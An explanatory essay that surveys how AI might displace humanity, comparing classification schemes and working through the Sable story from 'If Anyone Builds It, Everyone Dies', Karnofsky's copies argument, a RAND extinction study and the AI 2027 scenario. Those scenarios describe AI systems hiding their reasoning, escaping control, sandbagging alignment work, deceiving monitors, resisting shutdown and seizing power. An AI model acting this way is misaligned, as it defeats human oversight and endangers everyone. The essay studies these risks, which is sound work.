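# How another intelligence could displace humanity: extinction, subjugation and marginalisation

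## What displacement means and what separates its outcomes

Displacement is any outcome in which another intelligence replaces humanity in shaping the future. That intelligence could be artificial intelligence (AI), a human mind copied onto a computer, or a civilisation from another planet. The first two are post-biological, meaning that they do not run on living tissue. Most of the literature is about AI, and much of it is about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord explained the basic worry using the example of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are intelligent, but humans control their fate because humans reason, learn and cooperate better. If machines surpassed humans in these abilities, humanity's fate could depend on machines in the same way.

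Humans have wiped out some species, penned others and built over the habitat of many more, and an intelligence that displaced humanity could likewise leave people in very different situations. In one future, an AI has taken the planet's land and energy for its own project, and every human is dead. In another, people have food, housing and medicine, but machines govern them and put down any attempt to change the arrangement. In a third, people are richer than anyone alive today and are not held down by force, but machines run the firms, laboratories, armies and ministries, and no important work depends on humans.

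These futures differ in who is alive, who decides, whether anyone can undo the displacement, and whether anyone had to intend it. The same four questions apply to any other case of displacement.

Extinction leaves no human to make decisions or to reverse what happened. It need not be intended, since people may have died only because a project needed the land. Under subjugation, everyone may be alive, but the machines decide, and their rule lasts as long as they can maintain it. Subjugation is at least partly deliberate, because ruling includes keeping people from power. Marginalisation is harder to judge. In a world of rich and idle people, humans may still sign the papers, so it is difficult to say who decides. Nobody need have intended this result, since each step towards it may have been a sensible choice to give a job to a better worker. Whether people could reverse it depends on whether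 they still have the means to take decisions back, such as skills or legal authority that machines in fact obey.

Displacement can end in extinction, subjugation or marginalisation. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Subjugation means that humans survive under another intelligence that holds power over them and acts to keep it. Marginalisation means that humans survive but lose influence because others do the work and make the decisions, without anyone needing to suppress them.

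The literature usually calls the loss of human influence disempowerment, which covers both subjugation and marginalisation. (Some writers divide it differently, into relative disempowerment, where people lose their share of influence but still live well, and absolute disempowerment, where they lose the means to meet basic needs.) Subjugation and marginalisation are worth keeping apart because they need different explanations. Anyone who predicts subjugation has to explain how an opponent gained power and how it keeps that power from people who want it back. Someone who predicts marginalisation can leave out resistance, but has to explain why people who could take the work back do not, or why they can no longer do so by the time they want to. The remedies differ too, because a marginalised population has no ruler to overthrow. The border is blurred, since a marginalised population that tried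 to recover its influence and was stopped by the machines would then be subjugated.

Two more terms describe how displacement might start. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. A takeover is an event in which AI systems seize control that humans did not mean to give and cannot take back. It could lead to either extinction or subjugation.

### Early writers

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that machines would succeed man as master of the earth. He expected them to keep people alive, as humans keep horses and dogs, and thought people would live better than before because machines would still need them for feeding, repair and reproduction. The change would be slow, as more people each day gave their working lives to tending machinery. Butler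 called for the destruction of every machine and added that, if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. His letter therefore combines gradual change with subjugation, whereas later writers pair gradual change with marginalisation. Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, referred to Butler's novel *Erewhon* when he said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), adds to this history Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), and the mathematician Irving J. Good. Wiener warned in 1960 against entrusting machines with purposes that depart from what people want, which is close to the modern worry about misalignment, and Good wrote in the mid-1960s about the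 dangers of "ultraintelligent machines".

### How later writers classify the outcomes

Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, was the first of the modern writers to sort the possibilities systematically. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or cut down its potential drastically and for good. An existential catastrophe is that outcome when it actually happens. Bostrom put the possible catastrophes under four heads:

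- A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that ends Earth-originating intelligent life.
- A crunch leaves humans alive but stops them for ever from reaching posthumanity, a stage at which minds have abilities far beyond those of present humans.
- A shriek is a posthuman world that realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- A whimper is a posthuman civilisation that slowly and irrevocably loses the things people value.

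Bostrom lists superintelligence under more than one of these categories. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is a bang. In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. "Flawed superintelligence" is a shriek, which Bostrom describes only as a badly programmed superintelligence taking over and carrying out the faulty goals it was mistakenly given. Both entries involve the same programming error but different outcomes, so knowing the error is not enough to predict which outcome will follow. A shriek also may or may not leave any humans alive, because its definition concerns only how much of what is desirable comes about.

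In another entry under shrieks, the first superintelligence works properly. A small group of people controls it, selects its goals and imposes their own peculiar values on everyone else. That future might look much like the one with the flawed superintelligence, but here people intend the outcome.

The four categories are less useful for a question about power, because they rest on a mixture of tests, none of which depends on who makes the decisions. Bangs are defined by speed and death, crunches by a ceiling on development, and shrieks and whimpers by lost value. Bostrom even lists conquest by extraterrestrials as a whimper, reasoning that a civilisation spread across galaxies would take a long time to conquer. Subjugation therefore falls under more than one category. A world government that uses surveillance or mind control to keep humanity below the posthuman stage is a crunch, while an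 intolerant government that presides over a posthuman world is a shriek, although the people living under either might see little practical difference.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced the four categories with classes based on technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. Human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity. Permanent stagnation means that it survives but never reaches maturity. Flawed realisation means that it reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and cannot be corrected. Subsequent ruination means that it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently. The definition of existential risk stayed nearly the same, but it now specified that the potential at stake is potential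 for *desirable* development.

Bostrom also specified that "humanity" in these definitions means Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species. He reasoned that if people changed themselves so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a disaster, and that permanently preventing such changes might itself be one. But if machines killed every human being and went on to build a rich, inventive civilisation, intelligent life from Earth would not have ended, so on a literal reading this would not be "human extinction" in Bostrom's sense. It looks more like flawed realisation, where he places a similar case, a future in which machine intelligence has replaced biological intelligence but the machines have no conscious experience. If the machines were conscious and flourishing, and counted as successors (non-human or post-biological minds that continue humanity's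 history), it might not be an existential catastrophe at all. Under the biological definition, the death of every human being is extinction, and the value of what follows is a separate question.

Marginalisation is also most contentious on questions of value. Bostrom acknowledged that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination are partly evaluative ideas, whereas extinction and stagnation are descriptive. Two people could agree on every fact about the world of rich and idle humans but disagree about whether it was a catastrophe, because one thinks that steering one's own future matters in itself and the other cares only about how well people live.

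Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, dropped technological maturity as a criterion and classified outcomes by which bad feature of the future becomes locked in. A state of society is locked in if, once it is reached, nobody within that society can change it. Extinction is a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse is a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia is a world "with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". The examples he gave Fitch were a ruined environment that reduces people to foraging for ever and "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. He regards each such catastrophe as a single decisive event.

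Collapse may not involve displacement, since a planet of permanent foragers may have no other intelligence in charge of it. Subjugation fits easily under dystopia. Marginalisation fits only if the resulting world has little value, which returns to the disagreement about steering. Ord's subdivision of dystopias, as recorded in an entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), is more helpful here. An enforced dystopia is wanted by some of those living under it, a desired dystopia by most or all of them, and an undesired dystopia by nobody. The last category includes terrible worlds that nobody is trying to maintain. Whether people want a world is not quite the same question as whether anyone had to intend it, because people can come to like an arrangement that nobody planned, as Butler's contented domestic humans might.

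For a long time these non-lethal outcomes were a minor part of the subject. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the causes and likelihood of extinction, calls dystopian scenarios the "more esoteric" part of existential risk.

In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven published AI takeover scenarios by their causes and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart. The first is whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or grow step by step. The second is whether a single AI system takes over or many do. The third is what misaligned goals the systems have and how they came to have them. The goal that engineers set in training may be a poor version of what people want (an outer alignment failure), or the system may learn a different goal from the one they set (an inner alignment failure).

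Takeover scenarios that are alike in speed and in the number of AI systems involved can still differ in whether humans survive. Among the stories in which many systems gain influence gradually, Clarke and Martin thought that one gave roughly even odds of some humans being left alone, though mostly without power, while another had extinction as its only likely result. They traced the difference to how far the training goals were from what people want. Their definition of takeover requires only that AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future. A gradual shift of those decisions to such systems would qualify even if none of them seized control, so a list of "takeover scenarios" can include marginalisation without labelling it.

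### Why each outcome needs its own argument

The most recent of these schemes, in Sienicki and Sienicki's October preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), describes the state of the world directly, in terms of biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. Agency here means people's practical ability, through their institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the rules under which AI operates. It does not require them to supervise everything. The three descriptions need not share a scale, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against adding them up into a single number for how bad things are.

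Human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment are the endpoints, each a permanent loss on one dimension. Civilisation could collapse without humanity going extinct, because people live in many places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Killing the last survivors would therefore take something more than destroying the world's institutions. Humans could also be disempowered without a collapse if machines kept civilisation running. Nor would a collapse necessarily disempower humans permanently, since the survivors might still be the only ones making decisions about what was left. Even a disaster that killed most people could leave the rest able to recover.

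Extinction is a partial exception, which Sienicki and Sienicki allow for. The dead have no influence, so extinction entails a loss of human agency in the broad sense, but not the disempowerment of *surviving* humans, which is what most people mean by disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki's endpoint of permanent disempowerment covers both survivors under guard and survivors whom nobody needs, so it does not distinguish subjugation from marginalisation. Machines that rule people may go on to kill them, and machines that make people redundant may go on to rule them, but neither step is automatic, so each needs its own argument.

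Separating the three endpoints affects how one handles their probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki define the overall existential event as the occurrence of at least one endpoint, so avoiding it means avoiding all three. They point out that one cannot in general find the chance of doing so by multiplying the chances of avoiding each. If, for illustration, the chance of avoiding each endpoint is 90 per cent, the chance of avoiding all three is also 90 per cent when the losses occur in the same futures, but 70 per cent when they occur in entirely separate ones. Multiplication gives about 73 per cent, which is correct only if the endpoints are independent, and nothing in their framework supports that assumption.

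Calling displacement permanent is a further claim, and it requires a reason why recovery would remain impossible. A description of the world at one moment cannot establish this, because two societies with equally little human influence may have quite different prospects of regaining it. A forecast that recovery is unlikely cannot establish it either, because it expresses uncertainty about what will happen and is not evidence that recovery has become impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failing to recover by a given date does not prove permanence.

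Bostrom had made the same demand of collapse scenarios in 2013. One would expect survivors to rebuild eventually, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not. He also noted that a civilisation is less likely to stay stuck at one level or in one cycle over a longer period. His 2002 paper had classed a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as an "endurable" risk for humanity as a whole, though a horrible one, because humanity could eventually recover. By that standard, a century of machine rule that then fell apart would be displacement while it lasted, but not an existential catastrophe.

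This burden of proof differs between the outcomes. Extinction is difficult to bring about, since something has to reach every person, but its permanence then needs little argument (Bostrom considered whether another intelligent species might evolve, and thought it far from certain). Subjugation needs a mechanism that keeps the ruler in place, such as the surveillance and mind control that Bostrom imagined for his world government, and that mechanism has to keep working. Marginalisation seems the easiest outcome to drift into, because people hand over decisions all the time, but for the same reason its permanence is the hardest to establish. People who delegate usually keep the right to change their minds, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can rewrite the arrangement. Anyone arguing that marginalisation would be permanent has to explain how all of these would stop working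 without anyone trying to take them away.

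## Sudden extinction: the scenario of Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known argument that displacement would kill every human is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. By "it" they mean superintelligence, and they mean the rest of the title literally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025) states the claim more fully than the title does: everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions and with anything close to current techniques. Mowshowitz agrees, but would add "probably" before "dies".

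Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) explains that the book has three parts. The first gives the basic case that AI is dangerous, and the second tells a story about how humanity might go extinct.

### The story of Sable

The story takes place in the near future. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it opens as a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model (an AI that works through a problem in many steps before answering). Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, so its makers cannot simply read its thoughts. Galvanic runs it for sixteen hours on a large collection of mathematical problems.

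During the run, Sable works out that it could pursue its own goals better with more computing power and less supervision. It hides this conclusion, and copies of it escape the company's control. The copies acquire money and human helpers. Sable then causes a pandemic that comes in several waves, and the survivors turn to AI for medical treatment and to replace lost workers. In doing so, they build the computers and robots that Sable needs. Once the machines can maintain themselves, Sable no longer depends on people. It makes itself far more intelligent and expands its industry until the Earth is unlivable, and the last humans die.

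Sable needs human labour for most of the story, so killing everyone at the start would have defeated its purpose. Humanity loses control well before it dies out. In between, Sable holds power over people who do not realise it, which is a form of subjugation.

Sable's rise does not depend on a runaway leap in intelligence either, as Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, stresses in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He describes an AI that stalls at around human level, and says that Yudkowsky and Soares left out any feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, partly to show that humans could lose control without one. (The scenario AI 2027, from the same year, relies heavily on such a loop.) They based Sable's jump in ability on o3, an OpenAI model that had recently done unexpectedly well on ARC-AGI, a test made of unfamiliar puzzles.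 Sable also had features that existing systems did not, such as reasoning in numbers. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video retelling of the story, says the most powerful models lacked this ability but could plausibly gain it within a few years.

A story can show that a sequence of events is coherent without showing that it is likely, so any story about AI, pessimistic or optimistic, should be judged by the argument behind it. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, make a broader complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They had expected a book with this title to be full of evidence and found "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies". *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's critical review for the magazine Asterisk, finds some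 of the premises not fully explained. Bensinger argues that optimists also rely on stories about the future, such as that well-behaved AIs will restrain dangerous ones, or that each safety technique will arrive just before it is needed. He thinks the industry's actual conduct bears little resemblance to these stories.

### The argument

Without the story, the case has four premises.

1. Present training methods do not give developers precise control over an AI's goals, so a superintelligence built with them would have goals that nobody chose.
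2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after being switched off. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, whatever it ultimately wanted.
3. If humans resisted, a superintelligence could defeat them.
4. It would then put the Earth's matter and energy to its own uses, on a scale that left the planet unlivable for humans.

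If all four hold, everyone dies.

The claim about resources and shutdown is known as instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones. A person who wants to cure a disease and a person who wants to win an election both need money and need to stay alive. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would resist being switched off, since that would mean fewer paperclips. It would eventually turn everything within reach into paperclips or the means of making them, including farmland and human bodies, which are also made of usable atoms.

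The AI doesn't need to hate anyone for this to happen. People die for much the same reason that ants die when a builder pours foundations. Sienicki and Sienicki go further and argue that asking whether AI will "hate humanity" draws attention away from the things worth investigating, such as what a system is optimising for, which actions are open to it and whether anyone can intervene. Human death is a "side effect" in the sense that the AI doesn't seek it for its own sake, but some of the killing is still deliberate, as when Sable causes the pandemic as a means to something else.

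### Whether training would produce the wrong goals

Engineers train a modern AI rather than writing its goals into it. They start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, score its outputs, and use an algorithm to adjust the numbers repeatedly towards better scores. Many different sets of internal drives could produce the same high scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, using an example that Transformer's *Book Review* also highlights. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sweetness. That taste matched its original purpose only while people had few options. Once their descendants understood chemistry, they made sweeteners that satisfy the taste but contain almost no energy.

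The philosopher William MacAskill criticised this part of the case in a review on Twitter. He argued that engineers have tools that evolution lacked, and that current AIs are "imperfectly" aligned with what people want but not "catastrophically" misaligned. Bensinger accepts the point about tools, but replies that the comparison with evolution was only an illustration, which the argument doesn't need. He argues that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal forces that happen to balance out to give good performance. He sees signs of this in today's systems, including strange drives that appear even when companies try hard to make them behave normally. He adds that developers usually patch the symptom of a fault without finding its cause, so a model carefully kept within limits may break them when a user switches to Portuguese.

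Bensinger's main objection to "imperfect" alignment concerns what happens as an AI gains options. He quotes Yudkowsky's worry that training may get some of the AI's goals roughly right for the situations it covers, while the outcome that best satisfies those goals in other situations is nothing like what the developers hoped for. Suppose an assistant has learned to value signs of approval from users. While it can only answer questions, it gets the most approval by giving helpful answers. If it could redesign its surroundings, it might find a much better source of approval signals, which need not involve contented users.

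This is a good reason not to infer from a chatbot's politeness that a superintelligence would be safe, but a weaker reason for near-certainty that every available method will fail. MacAskill makes this objection in a comment under Bensinger's post. Bensinger had said that MIRI regards present safety work as insufficient, not irrelevant, and MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient, even with help from AIs of roughly human ability and extra time gained through close supervision. Another commenter asks why anyone should be confident that such work will be enough. The burden of proof matters a great deal here, because a reader who wants evidence of safety before anyone builds a superintelligence can accept everything MacAskill says about uncertainty and still want to stop.

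MacAskill is optimistic largely because he expects a period between today's systems and superintelligence, which he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares skip over. Humans might first align or control an AI slightly below human level, then work with that AI to align the next, and so on. Each generation would also show people more clearly what a superintelligence would be like. His best guess is that fully automated AI research would compress three to five years of progress at the current pace into one year. He gives a 10 to 20 per cent probability to a much larger acceleration.

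Bensinger doubts that progress will stay smooth. He notes that Paul Christiano, the researcher who did most to popularise the idea of gradual progress, put the chance of an abrupt takeoff at 30 per cent in 2018. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise this to 50 per cent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he then lost. But Bensinger also thinks a gradual rise would hardly improve humanity's odds, and he compares the AI to a general who might stage a coup. Even if the general gets only one new soldier a day, his army will eventually be large enough for a coup to succeed, and tests of his loyalty before that day are poor evidence of how he will behave after it. Unlike the general, an AI would also have a mind that changed as its power grew.

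Bensinger does not expect much from AI assistants either. An AI asked to help solve alignment might be as stumped as its makers, be confidently wrong, clearly fail to make progress, or see that helping is against its own interests and sabotage the work. He suspects that any system intelligent enough for the job would also be intelligent enough to notice that its goals differ from those of the people it works for. He is guessing, though, about how much ability each requires, and gives no measurements. MacAskill's stepwise approach can get started only if an AI can do useful alignment research at a lower level of ability than it needs for successful sabotage.

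### Whether it would seek power

Instrumental convergence shows that power is useful, but not that a particular AI will seize it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this depends on the system and the constraints around it. A machine may face penalties for disobedience, have goals limited to one small task, or gain nothing from resources beyond a certain point.

MacAskill gives the example of an AI that is misaligned and very powerful but so averse to risk that it would prefer a guaranteed share of what it wants to a gamble on taking everything. Humans could offer such an AI a deal. Bensinger replies that leaving humans in charge can also be risky for the AI, because they might build a rival with fewer scruples. He compares this to a group project, where taking over can feel safer than leaving the work to others. He also expects promises to stop influencing the AI once it can take over without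 needing anything in return. MacAskill's response to doubts about such deals is that people should make sure they *can* make them.

A risk-averse AI might therefore be safe for a time, which could be valuable if people used it well. But the danger returns when takeover becomes the safer option for the AI, unless it values keeping promises for their own sake or humans still control something it needs.

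Someone who thinks each of the four premises is 90 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all four hold at about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). To reach 95 per cent, they would need to be nearly 99 per cent confident in each premise on average. The calculation shows how certain the premises must be to support the claim in the book's title, though it is not a full estimate of the danger, since extinction could also happen by another route.

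Bensinger makes a similar calculation in the other direction, listing what he thinks MacAskill must believe to expect a race to superintelligence to turn out well: that alignment is fairly easy, that there will be enough time, that the careful companies will make no important mistake, and that someone will restrain the careless ones. He says it would be hard to be more than 90 per cent confident of all this together, which leaves at least a one in ten chance of ruin. MacAskill replies that he does not hold several of these views, and that the book argues for much more than a one in ten chance of ruin. He puts the existential risk from AI takeover at between 1 and 40 per cent (1 to 10 per cent in an earlier podcast interview), without separating takeovers that kill people from those that leave them alive. He calls this risk high and favours slowing the most dangerous phase of development,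 so he disputes the claim that everyone would die far more than the danger itself.

### Whether AI could defeat humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would easily win a conflict with humanity. They compare it to a chess program far stronger than its human opponent, who cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. However, chess players start with equal armies and can see every piece on the board. In a real conflict, an AI would start without factories or soldiers and would have to learn some things through slow physical experiments.

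Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI would not need to be superintelligent to win. He set aside the question of why AIs would attack and asked whether they could succeed if they tried. He imagined an AI with no body that could do anything a person working remotely can do. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the company that had trained it could use the same hardware to run a great many copies. The number of copies that could work for a year is

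*N* = (computing power used in training) ÷ (computing power one copy uses in a year).

Karnofsky estimated several hundred million copies, using figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that forecasts AI progress from comparisons with biological brains. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to run more copies per machine, which might bring their numbers into the billions.

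Karnofsky answered the obvious objections. Switching off the servers would not work if people realised too late what the copies were doing, or if the copies had found human allies and secured hardware elsewhere. A balance of power between the AIs of many companies would protect people only if those AIs did not side with one another. There would probably be warning signs, as there are before revolutions, but revolutions still catch governments unprepared because people waiting for an opportunity can act together quickly once they see one.

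The number depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to train an AI compared with running it. If an AI needed a hundred times more computing power to do a day's work, there would be a few million copies instead of several hundred million, which would be much less like a rival civilisation. The copies would also have to coordinate against humans in secret, which Karnofsky assumed and did not try to prove. His argument implies that the premise about defeating resistance does not require godlike intelligence. It does not show that humans would go extinct, since by "defeat" he meant that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained.

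### Whether every human could die

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with a long history of studying nuclear war, tested the last step of this scenario. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American (*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, 2025) that his team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try.

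Vermeer's team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, Vermeer expects some people to survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter, because there are too few weapons to hit everyone or irradiate all the usable farmland. The team judged a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, though an AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change, even if an AI accelerated it, would leave people somewhere to live, but the team could not rule out extinction from a much more extreme, deliberate heating of the planet.

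Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to meet four conditions:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
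- It would need to keep going without human support, since finishing the job would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

The team thinks an attempt would fail if any of these were missing, but finds it plausible that someone could build an AI that met all four, perhaps without meaning to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a trade-press report on the study, emphasises that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could do considerable damage if people gave it the instructions, access and authority to do so.

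Sable meets the last three of Vermeer's conditions. It takes over physical systems, gets human help while hiding, and waits until it can do without people. But it never adopts extinction as an objective in its own right. Vermeer's team at RAND studied an AI carrying out a campaign to kill everyone, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to die mostly as a side effect of an AI pursuing other goals. The RAND study therefore tests only part of their fourth premise. It also covers only three known threats, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to invent means that nobody has thought of. Neither RAND's study nor any other could rule those out, but this also makes the claim very difficult to test, a complaint that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make about the book in general.

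Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that the study's treatment of time makes it overconfident. An AI that had already taken control could have billions of years to find isolated survivors, and historical genocides show how much killing a ruler can do with simple technology. This is a strong reply if the AI's control is complete and lasting. The argument then depends largely on whether the AI can gain that control, since scattered communities do have a chance while people elsewhere can still resist, recover or interfere.

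Extinction remains much harder to bring about than collapse because people are so scattered. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would not have to kill everyone directly, but it would have to kill virtually all humans and leave the rest unable to support themselves or reproduce. Vermeer writes that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than that, a catastrophe would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent. The last few thousand people may be harder to kill than the first several billion, since they are likely to be the most remote, the best prepared or the luckiest.

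Being scattered protects people from threats that have to find them, but it helps much less if the whole planet changes, as in the book's ending. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. Adding a fifth as much heat, or 24,000 terawatts, would warm the surface by about 5 per cent of its absolute temperature, some 13°C, before any feedback from clouds or ice, because the power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Human civilisation now uses about 20 terawatts, less than a thousandth of that added heat.

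An industry of that size is physically possible, and an AI indifferent to people would have no reason of its own to stop building before reaching that size. But the industry would take time to build. Unless the AI had killed people earlier for some other reason, they would be alive for much of that time, under the power of an AI that no longer needed them.

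## Takeover in stages: the scenario AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) sets out, with dates, how people might come to live under an AI that no longer needed them, and how they might then die. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI development. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and splits into two endings in October 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the "race" ending first and found it the most plausible. They added the "slowdown" ending to show how humans might stay in control from the same starting point, and they recommend neither.

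None of the five writers expected events to match the story in detail. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median dates were somewhat later.

### AI takes over AI research

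OpenBrain uses its AIs mainly to build better AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure how much this speeds up research with a multiplier. At 1.5, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September, when 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 run at about 50 times human speed. Overall AI progress speeds up by less than the multiplier, because about half of it comes from adding computing power, which the AIs cannot yet speed up. In June, for example, a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times faster.

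By then most of OpenBrain's human researchers can contribute nothing useful, and they are losing the ability to check the AIs' work. The AIs reason in long strings of numbers, as Sable does, and people need several days to verify what Agent-4's predecessor, Agent-3, does in one. OpenBrain therefore has each generation of AI watch the next. Training rewards success at difficult tasks, but where nobody can check an answer, it can't distinguish one that is honest from one that only looks honest, so Agent-3 learns to look good. After far more of this training, Agent-4 wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown (instrumental convergence would predict the last two). Unlike Sable, it doesn't try to escape. OpenBrain is about to let it design its own successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself.

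The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain. Agent-4 gets better at some alignment work when researchers add random noise to its network, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover. But each sign could have an innocent explanation, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, government officials join OpenBrain's managers on an Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

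The scenario depends heavily on the AIs reasoning in a form that people cannot read. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that the AIs that automate research may still think in English that mostly reflects their actual reasoning. In that case people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be more hopeful.

### Governments hand over authority

Agent-5 is ready in November 2027 and gains trust by ordinary lobbying. Its creators already want to believe that it is safe, its advice is excellent, and it makes sure the committee sees reassuring evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not give it any power to hypnotise people, and think the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult it directly, and most people with access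 spend hours a day doing so. The economy is booming, and people are celebrating. Agent-5 could attempt an open coup, but it waits because humans could probably still switch it off. December is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

In 2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying AI-designed weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones and let the AIs run them. Human workers come for the high wages and build robot factories, with the AI directing every step through their phones and glasses. As in the story of Sable, they are building the machines that will make them unnecessary. By the end of the year the factories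 produce a million robots a month.

The American and Chinese AIs have different goals, but neither wants a war. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which a single new AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 carries out a compromise between the two AIs, though both governments believe it will serve their peoples. Karnofsky had warned that rival AIs would protect humanity only as long as they did not side with one another.

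### Prosperity, then extinction

Most diseases now have cures, poverty has ended and the world is at peace. Leaders and managers go through the motions of their jobs, and nearly everyone else lives on a luxurious basic income. People know that the machines could overpower them, but they trust the machines more with each week that passes without trouble.

By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. It builds around them for about three months, then kills everyone. It does this because people are in the way, and it can do so without loss because they have been economically obsolete since 2029. It keeps scans of their brains for study or possible revival.

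By 2035 the Earth also has bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like rooms and excitedly approve of everything the machines do, which satisfies some of the drives Agent-4 acquired. The comparison leaves open whether these creatures count as human, since many biologists class dogs and wolves as one species, but *AI 2027* treats humanity as gone.

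| Stage | Who is alive? | Who decides? | Can people undo it? | Does anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, to September 2027 | Everyone | Humans, relying on work they cannot check | Yes, by going back to an older model | OpenBrain intends the automation, but not the loss of control |
| Growing authority, late 2027 and 2028 | Everyone | Humans on paper, Agent-5 increasingly in practice | Probably not after December 2027 | Agent-5 does, while officials intend only to beat China |
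| Prosperity, 2029 | Everyone | Consensus-1, behind human office-holders | No | The AIs do |
| After mid-2030 | No humans | Consensus-1 | Only if the AI chose to revive them | Consensus-1 does, to clear space |

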